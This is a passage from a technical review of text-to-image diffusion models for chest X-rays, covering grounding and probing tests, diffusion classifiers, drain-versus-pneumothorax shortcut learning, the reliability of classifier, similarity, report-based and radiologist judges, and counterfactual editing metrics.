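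Another explanation is that the start token could hold the meaning of the whole phrase, much as the end-of-string token can in CLIP. This is possible because each of CXR-BERT's vectors can include information from the entire phrase, including later words. Giving the model the same scan with a different phrase would help to decide between the two explanations. If the start token's map moved to the newly named finding, that would show that the map depends on the text. In CLIP, the start token's vector is the same for every prompt, which makes it a much better control.

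The other result comes from a test in which Nützel and colleagues removed the real scan. In the main test, they gave the model a freshly noised copy of the patient's scan at every step. In this one, the model started from pure noise and generated its own image from the phrase, and they scored the resulting maps against the real patient's box. The table shows the average CNR for six frozen encoders.

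| Text encoder | Real scan at every step, with guidance | No real scan, with guidance | No real scan, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-BERT | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| RadBERT | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Med-KEBERT | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

CXR-BERT's fall from 1.23 to 0.23 comes from two changes. Removing the real scan alone lowers the score to 0.77, and turning off classifier-free guidance accounts for the rest. Some fall is inevitable without the real scan, because a phrase such as "patchy opacity" doesn't say where the opacity is. A perfect generator could put it in the other lung, and an accurate map of that image would then miss the box marked on the real patient's scan.

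The 0.77 is more worrying for the grounding test because the CXR-BERT model scored higher without the patient's scan than the frozen CLIP model did with it. Much of a good score can therefore come from the words and from where diseases usually appear. The table also undermines the advice to simply freeze the encoder, since all six were frozen and their scores with the real scan ranged from 0.40 to 1.23. The medical encoders CXR-CLIP and Med-KEBERT did worse than general-purpose CLIP.

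These grounding scores measure how well a model matches text to a disease that is already visible in a noised scan. In the early steps of generation, the disease does not yet have a location to match. A direct test would be to record the attention maps while the model generates an image, ask radiologists to mark the finding in that image, and compare the two. Even a perfect match would show only that the word's attention weight is high where the finding appears, not that the word caused the finding.

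### Controls for a grounding test

An average-location baseline would test whether a model's map locates a finding better than a guess based on where that finding usually appears. For each finding, researchers would average the bounding boxes of all the other patients and score the result as if it were the model's map. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so this average should score well on cardiomegaly without using a model.

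In their later work on retraining location words, Vilouras and colleagues did something similar, using 1,000 annotated scans to calculate a soft-edged spot at the typical position of each part of the chest. But they used these spots as training targets, not as a baseline. They also scored spots placed using the correct boxes, and the average CNR of 2.11 served as a practical ceiling. Their model's improvement from 0.93 to 1.37 would be easier to interpret if they had also scored the spots at the typical positions.

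Another control uses prompts for findings that the scan doesn't show. If the map for "pneumothorax" highlights the effusion in a patient who has only an effusion, it is marking abnormal tissue in general. For a healthy scan, the map should be weak everywhere. Halving every value leaves the CNR unchanged, so the healthy-scan test has to compare the original attention weights.

Swapping left and right in the prompt would show whether the attention map depends on the scan or the text. If a scan with a left pneumothorax is paired with the prompt "right pneumothorax", the map should stay on the left if it depends on the visible air and move to the right if it depends on the location word.

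An experiment on everyday images suggests that a word's attention map can reflect other words in the prompt. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 on pictures of a carrot beside an eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot", the map for "carrot" highlighted the carrot, but with "a purple carrot" it highlighted the eggplant. The adjective can redirect the noun's map because the vector for "carrot" includes information from the word before it. In the same way, the word "left" could account for much of the map for "pneumothorax" in a prompt that mentions a "left pneumothorax".

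The most informative control is to delete a word and measure how the generated image changes. With $G(y,\varepsilon)$ as the image that the model generates from prompt $y$ and starting noise $\varepsilon$, and $a$ as some measurement of that image, such as the area of visible air, the effect of a word $w$ is

$$\Delta_w=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[a\big(G(y,\varepsilon)\big)-a\big(G(y_{-w},\varepsilon)\big)\right]$$

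where $y_{-w}$ is the prompt without the word. Using the same noise for both images removes most of the random variation.

Deleting a word from the prompt also changes the end-of-string token's vector, so this test alone can't show which token's vector the model used. Researchers would need to swap individual vectors, keeping the one for "pneumothorax" but taking the end-of-string and padding vectors from a prompt for a healthy chest, and then doing the reverse. If the collapsed lung disappears only when the end-of-string and padding vectors are replaced, the model uses those vectors, and the poor attention map for the disease word is weak evidence about how well the model understands the prompt. Neither Dombrowski and colleagues nor Nützel and colleagues report such a test.

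A severity word such as "mild" could have a large effect on the size of an effusion without changing how well the effusion's attention map matches a box. Vilouras and colleagues found that removing such words barely changed the average CNR, but this is not enough to support their conclusion that the models largely ignore them.

### Probes on internal states

A probe is usually a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers while leaving the model unchanged. Vilouras and colleagues (2024) describe earlier work in which a shallow network needed only a few labelled images to learn to outline objects from a diffusion model's image features. A similar probe on an X-ray generator might predict whether a scan contains a pneumothorax, a drain, or both.

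A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is often unsurprising. A drain that is still visible in a lightly noised scan will almost certainly be detectable in the network's features. A probe on the text encoder should also easily distinguish prompts that mention pneumothorax from prompts that don't, because different words produce different vectors. Neither result would show what the denoising network does with the information. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a small classifier may be unable to recover information that later layers can use.

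Researchers can train the same probe on the noised scan itself to see whether the generator's features add anything. If the probe does equally well on the scan, they don't. To test whether the model uses the features that the probe relies on, researchers would have to alter them and check whether the finding changes in the finished image. If erasing the drain from those features also removed the collapsed lung, that would be strong evidence that the model represents the two together.

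### Comparing denoising errors

A diffusion classifier needs no extra network, because it uses the generator's own noise predictions. Researchers add noise to a real scan and ask the model to predict that noise with each of two rival prompts. The prompt that gives the smaller error wins. For a pneumothorax prompt $y_1$ and a rival prompt $y_0$, the score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y_0))\rVert_2^2-\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y_1))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

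A positive score favours pneumothorax. Both prompts have to use the same noise, because the prompt affects the error much less than the noise does. Suppose one noise pattern gives errors of 0.210 for $y_0$ and 0.208 for $y_1$, while another gives 0.340 and 0.337. The pneumothorax prompt, $y_1$, has the lower error both times, but comparing 0.210 from the first pattern with 0.337 from the second would favour $y_0$. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that the noisy image largely determines the size of the error in Stable Diffusion.

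This method comes closer than a probe to testing what the model uses, because the same noise predictions produce the generated images. But it starts from real scans, and it shows only that the prompt helps the model predict something in the scan, which could be a drain rather than the disease.

In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) applied it to 20,404 chest X-rays from CheXpert, half with a pleural effusion and half with no finding. They compared the prompts at 501 noise levels and counted each comparison as one vote. Stable Diffusion v2 was right 48.8% of the time before fine-tuning, which is about chance, and 85.0% afterwards. A conventional classifier, ResNet-50, reached 91.6%.

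The fine-tuned model's noise predictions clearly depend on the prompt. However, the effusion prompt described "a sick patient with pleural effusion", while the alternative described a scan with no finding, so a drain, a monitoring wire or a bedside view could have helped the model classify the scans. CheXpert has a label for support devices, but Favero and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for scans with and without them.

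The method did much worse on pneumothorax. Vilouras and colleagues used the prompts "pneumothorax" and "No acute cardiopulmonary process" with their original frozen-encoder generator and got an AUC-ROC of 0.52, close to chance. They then gave more weight to errors in the areas that an attention map highlighted. With maps from their retrained model, the AUC-ROC was 0.59 for scans whose maps overlapped well with the radiologists' boxes and 0.47 for the rest. Better maps therefore helped somewhat, but an AUC-ROC of 0.59 is still weak.

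These two studies used different models, findings and prompts, so they don't contradict each other. A model that scores near chance may still be able to draw a pneumothorax, because the score sums errors over the whole image and a thin rim of air covers very little of it.

Fathi and colleagues showed with everyday images that the area a feature covers affects a diffusion classifier's choice of caption. The classifier chose the correct caption 95% of the time when two captions differed in the largest object, but 59% of the time when they differed in a smaller one. OpenCLIP, an ordinary image-text model, scored 77% on the smaller objects. Changing the background's colour lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91% to 77%, and changing its texture lowered it to 72%, while OpenCLIP stayed above 90%. In an X-ray, a change of view alters almost every part of the image, so it could easily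 affect the classifier's choice more than a small pneumothorax does.

### Learning both features but relying on one

A generator has to learn both the disease and the features that accompany it, but its classifications need not depend on both equally. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found that classifiers built from generative models often rely less on shortcuts than standard classifiers do. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, their diffusion classifier detected tumours with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for a standard classifier.

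They explain the difference with a simple model that has one genuine feature and one shortcut. The genuine feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut points to the right class 90% of the time. Their simple generative classifier gives each feature a weight based on how far apart the classes are and how much the feature varies within a class. With plenty of data and independent features, this is

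$$\text{weight}=\frac{\text{difference between the class means}}{\text{variance within a class}}$$

If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its class means are 1.6 apart and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is $1.6/0.36\approx 4.4$. At $\sigma=0.15$, the genuine feature has a weight of $2/0.0225\approx 89$, so the shortcut hardly matters. At $\sigma=0.6$, the genuine feature's weight falls to $2/0.36\approx 5.6$, and the shortcut matters nearly as much. When Li and colleagues made this change in their experiments, the generative classifier lost its advantage over the ordinary one.

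Pneumothorax may be close to the second case. It varies in size, side and shape, and can be hard to distinguish from normal lung, while a drain is bright and easy to recognise. A generator could therefore model both correctly and still weight the drain heavily when it classifies a scan. This is only an analogy, because X-rays are far more complicated than two numbers, and drains vary too.

### Scans with a drain but no pneumothorax

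Overall accuracy can't show whether a diffusion classifier relies on drains. In the German scans that Rueckel and colleagues examined, a classifier that looked only for drains would be right for 74.9% of patients with a pneumothorax on one side and 87.3% of those without a pneumothorax. Its average of 81% would look respectable even though it ignored the lungs.

The informative scans are those in which the disease and the drain point to different answers:

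| Scan | Answer if the model relies on the air | Answer if the model relies on the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
| Neither | No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |

The classifier that looks only for drains would always be wrong on the two middle rows. The German data contain more than 450 such scans, enough to detect a large effect.

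The two prompts being compared should differ only in the finding. For a scan with a chest tube, they should be "chest tube in place, pneumothorax" and "chest tube in place, no pneumothorax". If only one prompt mentioned the tube, it could have the lower error just because it helps the model predict the tube. Researchers should also record where in the image the errors differ. If the pneumothorax prompt reduces the error mainly along the tube, the model is relying on the tube, even when its answer is right.

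A map of the errors still doesn't show what the model would draw, so Fathi and colleagues ran the whole denoising process. For a picture of a table and a round clock, the prompt "a square table and another object" gave the clock square edges while the table barely changed. Without the word "square", the clock stayed round. The equivalent test for X-rays would add noise to a scan that shows a drain but no pneumothorax, then denoise it with the prompt "chest tube in place, pneumothorax". A model that has learned the disease should add air around the lung, while one that has learned only the drain would add nothing.

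## Whether the judges of generated images can be trusted

To count drains or collapsed lungs in generated images, a judge must decide what each image shows. The judge can be a classifier, an image-text similarity score, a report-writing model or a radiologist. Most automatic judges were trained on the same kind of hospital data as the generators, so they may share the generators' shortcuts and miss the resulting mistakes.

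### Classifiers that respond to the drain

*RadEdit* provides the clearest demonstration. Pérez-García and colleagues used their masks to remove the pneumothorax from real scans while keeping the chest drain, then ran two classifiers on the edited scans. One was trained on whole-image labels from CANDID-PTX, where scans with a drain almost always show a pneumothorax. The other was trained on a different dataset, SIIM-ACR, to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it.

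The team ran a similar test for COVID-19, removing signs of the disease but keeping the laterality markers and other traces of the hospital. One classifier had been trained on positive and negative scans from different sources, as in the study by DeGrave and colleagues, and the other on positive and negative scans from the same collection.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test scans | Accuracy on edited scans |
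|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, whole-image labels | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, with outlines | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, same collection | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The edited scans should not show the disease, so any detection is a false alarm. The weaker pneumothorax classifier gave a false alarm on about 82% of the scans where only the drain remained. This problem was hard to see in its ordinary test set because so few scans there showed a drain without a pneumothorax.

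Bad edits could also have caused the errors, for example by leaving part of the pneumothorax visible. But the stronger classifiers did much better on the same edited scans, so bad edits are unlikely to be the main cause. For pneumothorax, this comparison is an imperfect control because the two classifiers differed in their training data and design as well as in their use of outlines.

The COVID-19 results also show why accuracy on an ordinary test set is a poor way to choose a judge. A researcher using it would pick the classifier that scored 99.1% over the one that scored 74.4%, but the higher-scoring classifier relied almost entirely on the source of the scan.

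The edited scans show a drain but no collapsed lung, as would images from generator B, the earlier hypothetical model. If generator B's images resembled these scans, the weaker pneumothorax classifier would label about 82 of every 100 as pneumothorax, and the stronger one about 18.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found the same weakness without editing any scans. They trained a standard classifier on CheXpert scans chosen so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 25% of the other cases. They tested it on 100 scans divided equally among the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax.

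The classifier almost perfectly separated scans with both a pneumothorax and a drain from scans with neither, with an AUC-ROC of 0.995. But its AUC-ROC was only 0.226 at separating scans with a pneumothorax and no drain from scans with a drain and no pneumothorax. In about 77% of pairs with one scan from each of these last two groups, it gave the higher score to the scan without a pneumothorax.

Large pretrained image models reduced the problem but did not remove it. Kina and Petersen trained small classifiers on the features of two such models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, and these classifiers scored about 0.57 and 0.64 on the same difficult pairs. The drain labels came from another classifier, which had an AUC-ROC of only 0.84 on a small test set. They kept only that classifier's most confident predictions, but some labels are probably still wrong.

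### One added finding and many changed scores

Like drains, one disease can mislead a classifier by raising its score for another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this with *RoentMod*, which edits real scans using RoentGen's trained weights. It adds noise to a scan, at a level of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, then removes the noise using a prompt for the new finding, with a guidance weight of 4. It uses no masks, so the whole image can change.

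The researchers first checked the edits with a reader study. They edited 100 scans with no reported abnormality, adding one of eight findings at a time to each scan, which gave 800 images. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read half of the images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic and separately recorded which of the eight findings each image showed.

The requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of images for six of the eight prompts, including 92% for cardiomegaly and 93% for pleural effusion. It appeared in only 76% of images for emphysema (damaged, overinflated lung tissue) and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped both from the later tests. The eight prompts did not include pneumothorax.

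The edited images also showed findings that were not in the prompts. Cardiomegaly appeared in 92% of the images prompted for edema, which is reasonable because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other prompt, including hernia and lung mass. The readers did not score the original scans in this part of the study, so some of these hearts may have looked large to them before the edits. Even so, a judge should check for unrequested findings, because a score for the requested finding alone would have made the edits look almost faultless.

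Cooke and colleagues then ran four existing classifiers on scans before and after an edit. To make the classifiers comparable, they converted each score to a percentile, its rank among that classifier's scores for a large set of scans. All four classifiers changed their scores for diseases the prompt had not mentioned. Ark+, a large pretrained model, did this the least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

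Two of the four classifiers came from TorchXRayVision, a public library of X-ray models. The one trained on several datasets gave higher scores for every finding when the edit added a mass, an effusion, cardiomegaly or edema. This matters because Ji and colleagues used a classifier called XRV, apparently from the same library, to compare the features of ChexGen's images with those of real scans.

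A changed score isn't always an error, because if an edit for pneumonia also enlarges the heart, a classifier should raise its score for cardiomegaly. The team removed images with unexpected abnormalities from the classifier test, but only if those abnormalities were outside the eight findings. They also compared the scores with how often the readers had seen each pair of findings together. That comparison helps, but it applies to averages, so it can't show whether the classifier was right about a particular image.

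### Similarity scores and report-writing models

An image-text similarity score, such as CheXGenBench's alignment score, seems to avoid the need for a disease classifier. Pérez-García and colleagues used the same underlying model, BioViL-T, to discard bad edits. They calculated

$$S=\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

where $\Delta I$ is the change in the image's vector after the edit and $\Delta T$ is the change in the text's vector. A high score means that the image changed in the direction that the new text describes. They discarded edits that scored below 0.2, and warned that the model behind the score could itself be biased. If BioViL-T associates drains with pneumothorax, for example, it could favour edits that remove both.

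Similarity scores can also be unreliable when a prompt contains negation. "Pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" share most of their words, so their vectors can be close together despite their opposite meanings. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (Sheshappanavar, 2025) reports this weakness in CheXagent, a model that can retrieve chest X-rays matching a description. This is a serious limitation when judging edits, because many edits ask the generator to remove a finding.

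*CSEval* (Cronshaw, Vilouras and colleagues, 2026) compared BioViL-T with a different kind of judge, which turns the image back into text. Its 31 prompts combined four findings with different severities and locations, such as "small left pneumothorax". A generator trained on MIMIC-CXR produced ten images for each prompt, 310 in total.

CSEval scores each image as follows:

1. A report-writing model called MAIRA-2 describes the image and marks where each finding is.
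2. The software keeps only the sentences that describe a finding with a marked location.
3. Another model, RadGraph-XL, extracts the clinical terms and the relations between them from both the prompt and the remaining sentences.
4. The software calculates how much the two sets overlap.

The overlap is an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the report's items that also appear in the prompt, and $R$ is the share of the prompt's items that also appear in the report. If the prompt's items are "severe" and "cardiomegaly" and the report's only item is "cardiomegaly", then $P=1$, $R=0.5$ and the score is 0.67. Chambon and colleagues had used a similar method to test RoentGen.

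A radiologist also rated how well the images matched their prompts. A score of 0 meant no match, 1 meant the right disease with the wrong severity or location, and 2 meant a strong match. The table gives the averages.

| Finding | Images generated | BioViL-T similarity | CSEval's F1 | Radiologist (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 30 | 0.814 | 0.528 | 1.70 |
| Pleural effusion | 40 | 0.710 | 0.163 | 1.62 |
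| Opacification (cloudy areas of lung) | 120 | 0.556 | 0.105 | 0.92 |
| Pneumothorax | 120 | 0.597 | 0.043 | 0.14 |

The radiologist's ratings of the pneumothorax images averaged 0.14, so at most about 14% of the rated images can have shown even a partial match. Yet BioViL-T gave these images a slightly higher similarity score than the opacification images, which the radiologist rated far better. A researcher who relied on the similarity score would have missed the generator's worst failure.

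CSEval ranked the four findings in the same order as the radiologist, but its scores are hard to compare between findings. The radiologist rated cardiomegaly and effusion almost equally, while CSEval scored cardiomegaly more than three times as high. The prompts may explain part of this gap, since those for effusion also specify a side, so the report can be wrong about more details.

For individual images, Cronshaw and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that two judges rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation with the radiologist was 0.375 for CSEval and 0.291 for BioViL-T. Ignoring ties, CSEval agreed with the radiologist on about 69% of pairs and BioViL-T on about 65%, so CSEval's advantage is small.

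The correlations also seem to combine all four findings, which makes them less informative. If a judge ignored the images and gave cardiomegaly prompts high scores and pneumothorax prompts low scores, its scores would still correlate with the radiologist's. Separate correlations for each finding would show whether CSEval can distinguish a good pneumothorax image from a bad one.

The study tested only one generator and had only one rater, who knew which disease each image was meant to show. MAIRA-2, RadGraph-XL and the generator all learned from MIMIC-CXR, so MAIRA-2 and the generator could share an association between drains and pneumothorax. Cronshaw and colleagues did not score images with and without drains separately, so their results can't show whether this happened.

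### Judges that barely use the image

A researcher can also show an X-ray to a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text, and ask whether the X-ray contains a pneumothorax. But *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these models answer largely from the question rather than the image.

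Eight systems answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions, two of them without receiving an image. One of these text-only systems, MedGemma-27B-text, was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the five systems that received both the question and the image. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions in which every finding was present, where a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

Tests of generators can easily have the same flaw. If every prompt requests a pneumothorax and the judge is asked only about pneumothorax, a judge that always answers "yes" gives the generator a perfect score. LLaVA-Med-7B, one of the medical models in the study, answered "yes" to every question whatever the image showed.

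Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether a judge uses the image by replacing each X-ray with another patient's and keeping the question the same. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same finding, and change if only one of the two patients has it. Their score is the percentage of correct answers that change when the finding differs, minus the percentage that change when it is the same. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 100.

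MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the replacement scan differed in the finding and 23.9% when it did not, and the difference gives a score of 29.6 points. The four systems that clearly used the image scored between 22.7 and 41.8. A system can score well without recognising the disease, because scans with and without a finding also differ in devices and view positions. Scores were lower, at 16.1 to 33.5, on questions where both replacement scans had the same view as the original, so some of the apparent skill may come from the view.

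### Looking real and showing the requested finding

Radiologists remain the best available judges of generated images, but judging whether an image looks real is very different from judging whether it shows what the prompt requested. In several prominent reader studies from 2026, radiologists judged only whether the images looked real.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists examine 1,280 X-rays generated by general-purpose OpenAI and Google models, mixed with 320 real ones. The radiologists identified 45.0% of the generated images as synthetic and correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. They identified 56.1% of the images made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those made by starting from a real, normal scan.

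These results are weak evidence of whether the models drew the diseases correctly. The readers knew which finding each image was supposed to show, but they only had to decide whether the image was real, so a normal chest labelled "pneumothorax" could have passed. Wang and colleagues state that they did not check diagnostic correctness.

Another study, by Tordjman and colleagues, included images from RoentGen. According to the Radiological Society of North America, only 41% of the 17 radiologists in the study spontaneously noticed anything unusual about a set that included ChatGPT images. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that, once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they correctly classified 70% of the images in the RoentGen set. Half of those images were real, so guessing would have given 50%. This is evidence that RoentGen's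 images are realistic, but it doesn't show that they match their prompts.

In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) prompted RoentGen with either the name of a finding or "No" followed by the name. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, compared these images with real scans and with images from an older type of generator. When they tried to pick the synthetic image from a pair, they were undecided about 42% of the time and right in 50.4% of the remaining cases, which is no better than guessing.

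In a separate task, they judged whether each image showed the finding. The table gives the share of judgements that it did.

| Finding | Real scan, present | Real scan, absent | RoentGen, finding requested | RoentGen, "No" plus the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 48% | 37% | 92% | 78% |
| Enlarged heart | 85% | 30% | 100% | 47% |
| Lung opacity | 42% | 7% | 27% | 38% |
| Pleural effusion | 70% | 5% | 83% | 2% |

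RoentGen followed the effusion prompts very well, including those with the word "No". For atelectasis, "No" made little difference, and the readers saw lung opacity more often when the prompt ruled it out. They also saw an enlarged heart in nearly half of the images whose prompts ruled one out, which fits the unrequested cardiomegaly in the later RoentMod study.

The radiologists could barely detect atelectasis in real scans either, perhaps because the images were only 256 × 256 pixels. So the atelectasis result can't show precisely how well RoentGen follows the prompt. Each combination also had only about 20 images, so the reversed result for lung opacity could be partly chance.

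Devices can mislead human judges too. The two less experienced readers sometimes marked real scans as synthetic because they didn't recognise a pacemaker, catheter or surgical clip.

Bhattacharya, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI-Synthesized imaging*, also separated the two questions by having radiologists score anatomy, disease and image quality independently. Several standard generators produced images that looked plausible but often showed the anatomy or disease incorrectly. For CT, three radiological technologists in *Generation of Chest CT pulmonary Nodule Images by Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) rated realism separately from six properties of the nodule, such as its texture and the shape of its edges.

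### Making a judge safer

The most direct remedy for a biased classifier is to train it on data in which the disease and the device are not strongly linked. Where such data are scarce, Kina and Petersen correct the classifier's scores instead. They argue that a classifier learns a different starting probability of disease for scans with and without a drain. If the probability of pneumothorax in a group is $\pi_g$, a score $r$ can be adjusted to a common probability of 50% with

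$$r'=\frac{r/\pi_g}{r/\pi_g+(1-r)/(1-\pi_g)}$$

Suppose 75% of training scans with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. Adjusting for these rates lowers a score of 0.60 for a scan with a drain to 0.33 and raises a score of 0.40 for a scan without one to 0.67. The order reverses because the first score is below the rate for its group and the second is above it.

In practice, the team fitted a more flexible correction to each group. This raised the AUC-ROC on the difficult pairs from 0.226 to 0.73 but lowered it on the easy pairs from 0.995 to 0.73. The improvement on the difficult pairs means the network must have learned something about the disease as well as the drain. The corrected score reflects the network's ability more accurately, but it is still mediocre for a judge, and the correction requires knowing whether each image contains a drain.

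Training on synthetic images can also weaken the association a classifier learns between findings. When Cooke and colleagues added edited scans to a classifier's training data, most of its unwanted responses disappeared. Its AUC-ROC for edema rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on held-out scans from the same source as its real training data. However, each edit had added only one finding, and the new classifier tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. If used as a judge, such a classifier could score a generator too low for correctly drawing two requested findings in the same image.

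Training a classifier to outline the disease should make it rely more on the part of the scan that shows the disease. Rueckel and colleagues compared two such classifiers on scans from their German hospital. About half of the first classifier's pneumothorax training cases had outlines, and all of the second's did. For pneumothorax without a chest tube, the AUC-ROC was 0.60 for the first and 0.83 for the second. With a tube, the scores were 0.77 and 0.89, so the gap between cases with and without a tube shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The second classifier was also trained on scans from more hospitals, which may explain some of the improvement.

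It also helps to score the disease and the device separately, so that a researcher can tell whether a generator drew the disease, the drain or both. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a system that locates the lungs and then classifies pneumothorax and chest tubes separately. They report similar performance on scans with and without tubes. A dedicated drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the scans correctly.

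Hiding the prompt is the most important safeguard when people judge the images. The set should include real scans and some images generated from prompts for a normal chest or a different disease, so that judges can't assume the finding is there. At least two radiologists should read some of the same images, because experts can disagree widely, as the two who rated ChexGen did.

Whatever the judge, researchers should first test it on real scans in which the disease and the device come apart. The results can also help to correct its scores. Among generated images with a drain, let $q$ be the share that the judge labels as pneumothorax. Let $s$ be the share of real pneumothoraces with a drain that it detects, and $f$ its false-alarm rate on real scans with only a drain. The estimated share of generated images that really show a pneumothorax is

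$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The correction works much better with a good judge, because an error in the judge's false-alarm rate changes the estimate less. Suppose a judge detects 95% of real cases, has a false-alarm rate of 82%, and labels 90% of the generated images as pneumothorax. The corrected estimate is that 62% of the images show pneumothorax. If the false-alarm rate were actually 86%, the estimate would drop to 44%. Suppose a better judge has the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 18%, and labels 65% of the images as pneumothorax. The estimate is 61%, and raising the false-alarm rate by the same four points lowers it only to 59%.

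Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely requires many scans. If a judge gave 13 false alarms on the 16 suitable scans in the CANDID-PTX test set, its true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 96%. The German collection has many more such scans and would give a far more precise estimate.

Even a precise rate from real scans may not apply to generated ones, because a generator can draw faint or distorted drains that affect the judge differently. Radiologists who don't know the prompts should therefore also read a random sample of generated images, with and without drains, and record separately whether each image shows a collapsed lung and whether it shows a drain.

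## Whether changing one term in the prompt changes only that finding

The most direct test of a generator is to change one attribute in the prompt, keep the others the same, and measure all of them with a judge that scores the disease and the device separately. If the generator has learned pneumothorax together with drains, changing only the pneumothorax term should change the drains too.

Most published versions of this test edit a real patient's scan. Some editing models take only text, some take text and a mask, and others take structured inputs instead of text, with a separate number or label for each attribute.

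### Counterfactual inference in three steps

Many of these editors borrow a procedure from causal inference. It treats a scan $x$ as the output of a function, $x=f(u,a)$. Here $a$ is a list of attributes, such as effusion, view position, sex and age, and the noise $u$ stands for everything else about the image, including the shape of this patient's ribs. To show how the scan would have looked with an effusion, the software works in three steps:

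1. It recovers the noise by running the generator backwards with the patient's real attributes: $u=f^{-1}(x,a)$.
2. It changes the attribute, which turns the list $a$ into a new list $\tilde a$.
3. It regenerates the scan from the old noise and the new list: $\tilde x=f(u,\tilde a)$.

Nobody can scan the same patient at the same moment without the effusion, so there is no correct answer to compare the generated image with. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) therefore proposed three scores based on properties that any correct answer must have.

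Effectiveness is whether the edited scan shows the requested value, according to a judge. Researchers can use the same judges to check whether the other attributes stayed the same. Composition is how well the original scan survives when the software goes through all three steps but changes nothing. Reversibility is how well the original comes back when the software makes a change and then undoes it. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) writes the last two as distances, which should be as small as possible:

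$$\text{composition}=d\big(x,\,F(x,a,a)\big)$$

$$\text{reversibility}=d\big(x,\,F(F(x,a,\tilde a),\tilde a,a)\big)$$

$F(x,a,\tilde a)$ is the scan that results from changing the attributes of $x$ from $a$ to $\tilde a$, and $d$ measures how different two images are.

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites theorems showing that the three underlying properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. High scores for these properties guarantee much less than the properties themselves. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless model that always returns the original scan gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility.

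The scores can also miss the problem with drains. If an editor removes the drain whenever it removes a pneumothorax, and puts the same drain back when it restores the pneumothorax, its reversibility is perfect. Effectiveness would reveal the fault only if the evaluators also checked for drains.

### Changing an effusion with text, masks or structured inputs

Xing and colleagues compared the three kinds of editor in September 2026. Their own model, RadCF, takes structured inputs for view, sex, age and effusion. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion. The network learns a continuous path between noise and image, which the software can follow in either direction.

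RadCF was trained on 223,414 X-rays from CheXpert and then adapted to NIH-14, another public American collection. Adapting it took far less data than training a new model. With 5% of the NIH-14 training scans, the adapted model changed the view successfully in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same scans.

The team also adapted RadEdit's generator by removing its text encoder and training it to accept the same four inputs. They then used several editing models to change the effusion in 1,000 NIH-14 scans. SDXL, a general text-to-image model, received only text, while RadEdit received text and a mask. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds structured inputs differently, by leaving the original generator unchanged and training a small network alongside it.

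| Editor | Effusion changed as requested | View kept | Sex kept | Error in apparent age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, text only | 77.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% | 15.0 years |
| RadEdit, text and mask | 56.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 7.0 years |
| RadEdit's generator with Causal-Adapter | 53.1% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 6.5 years |
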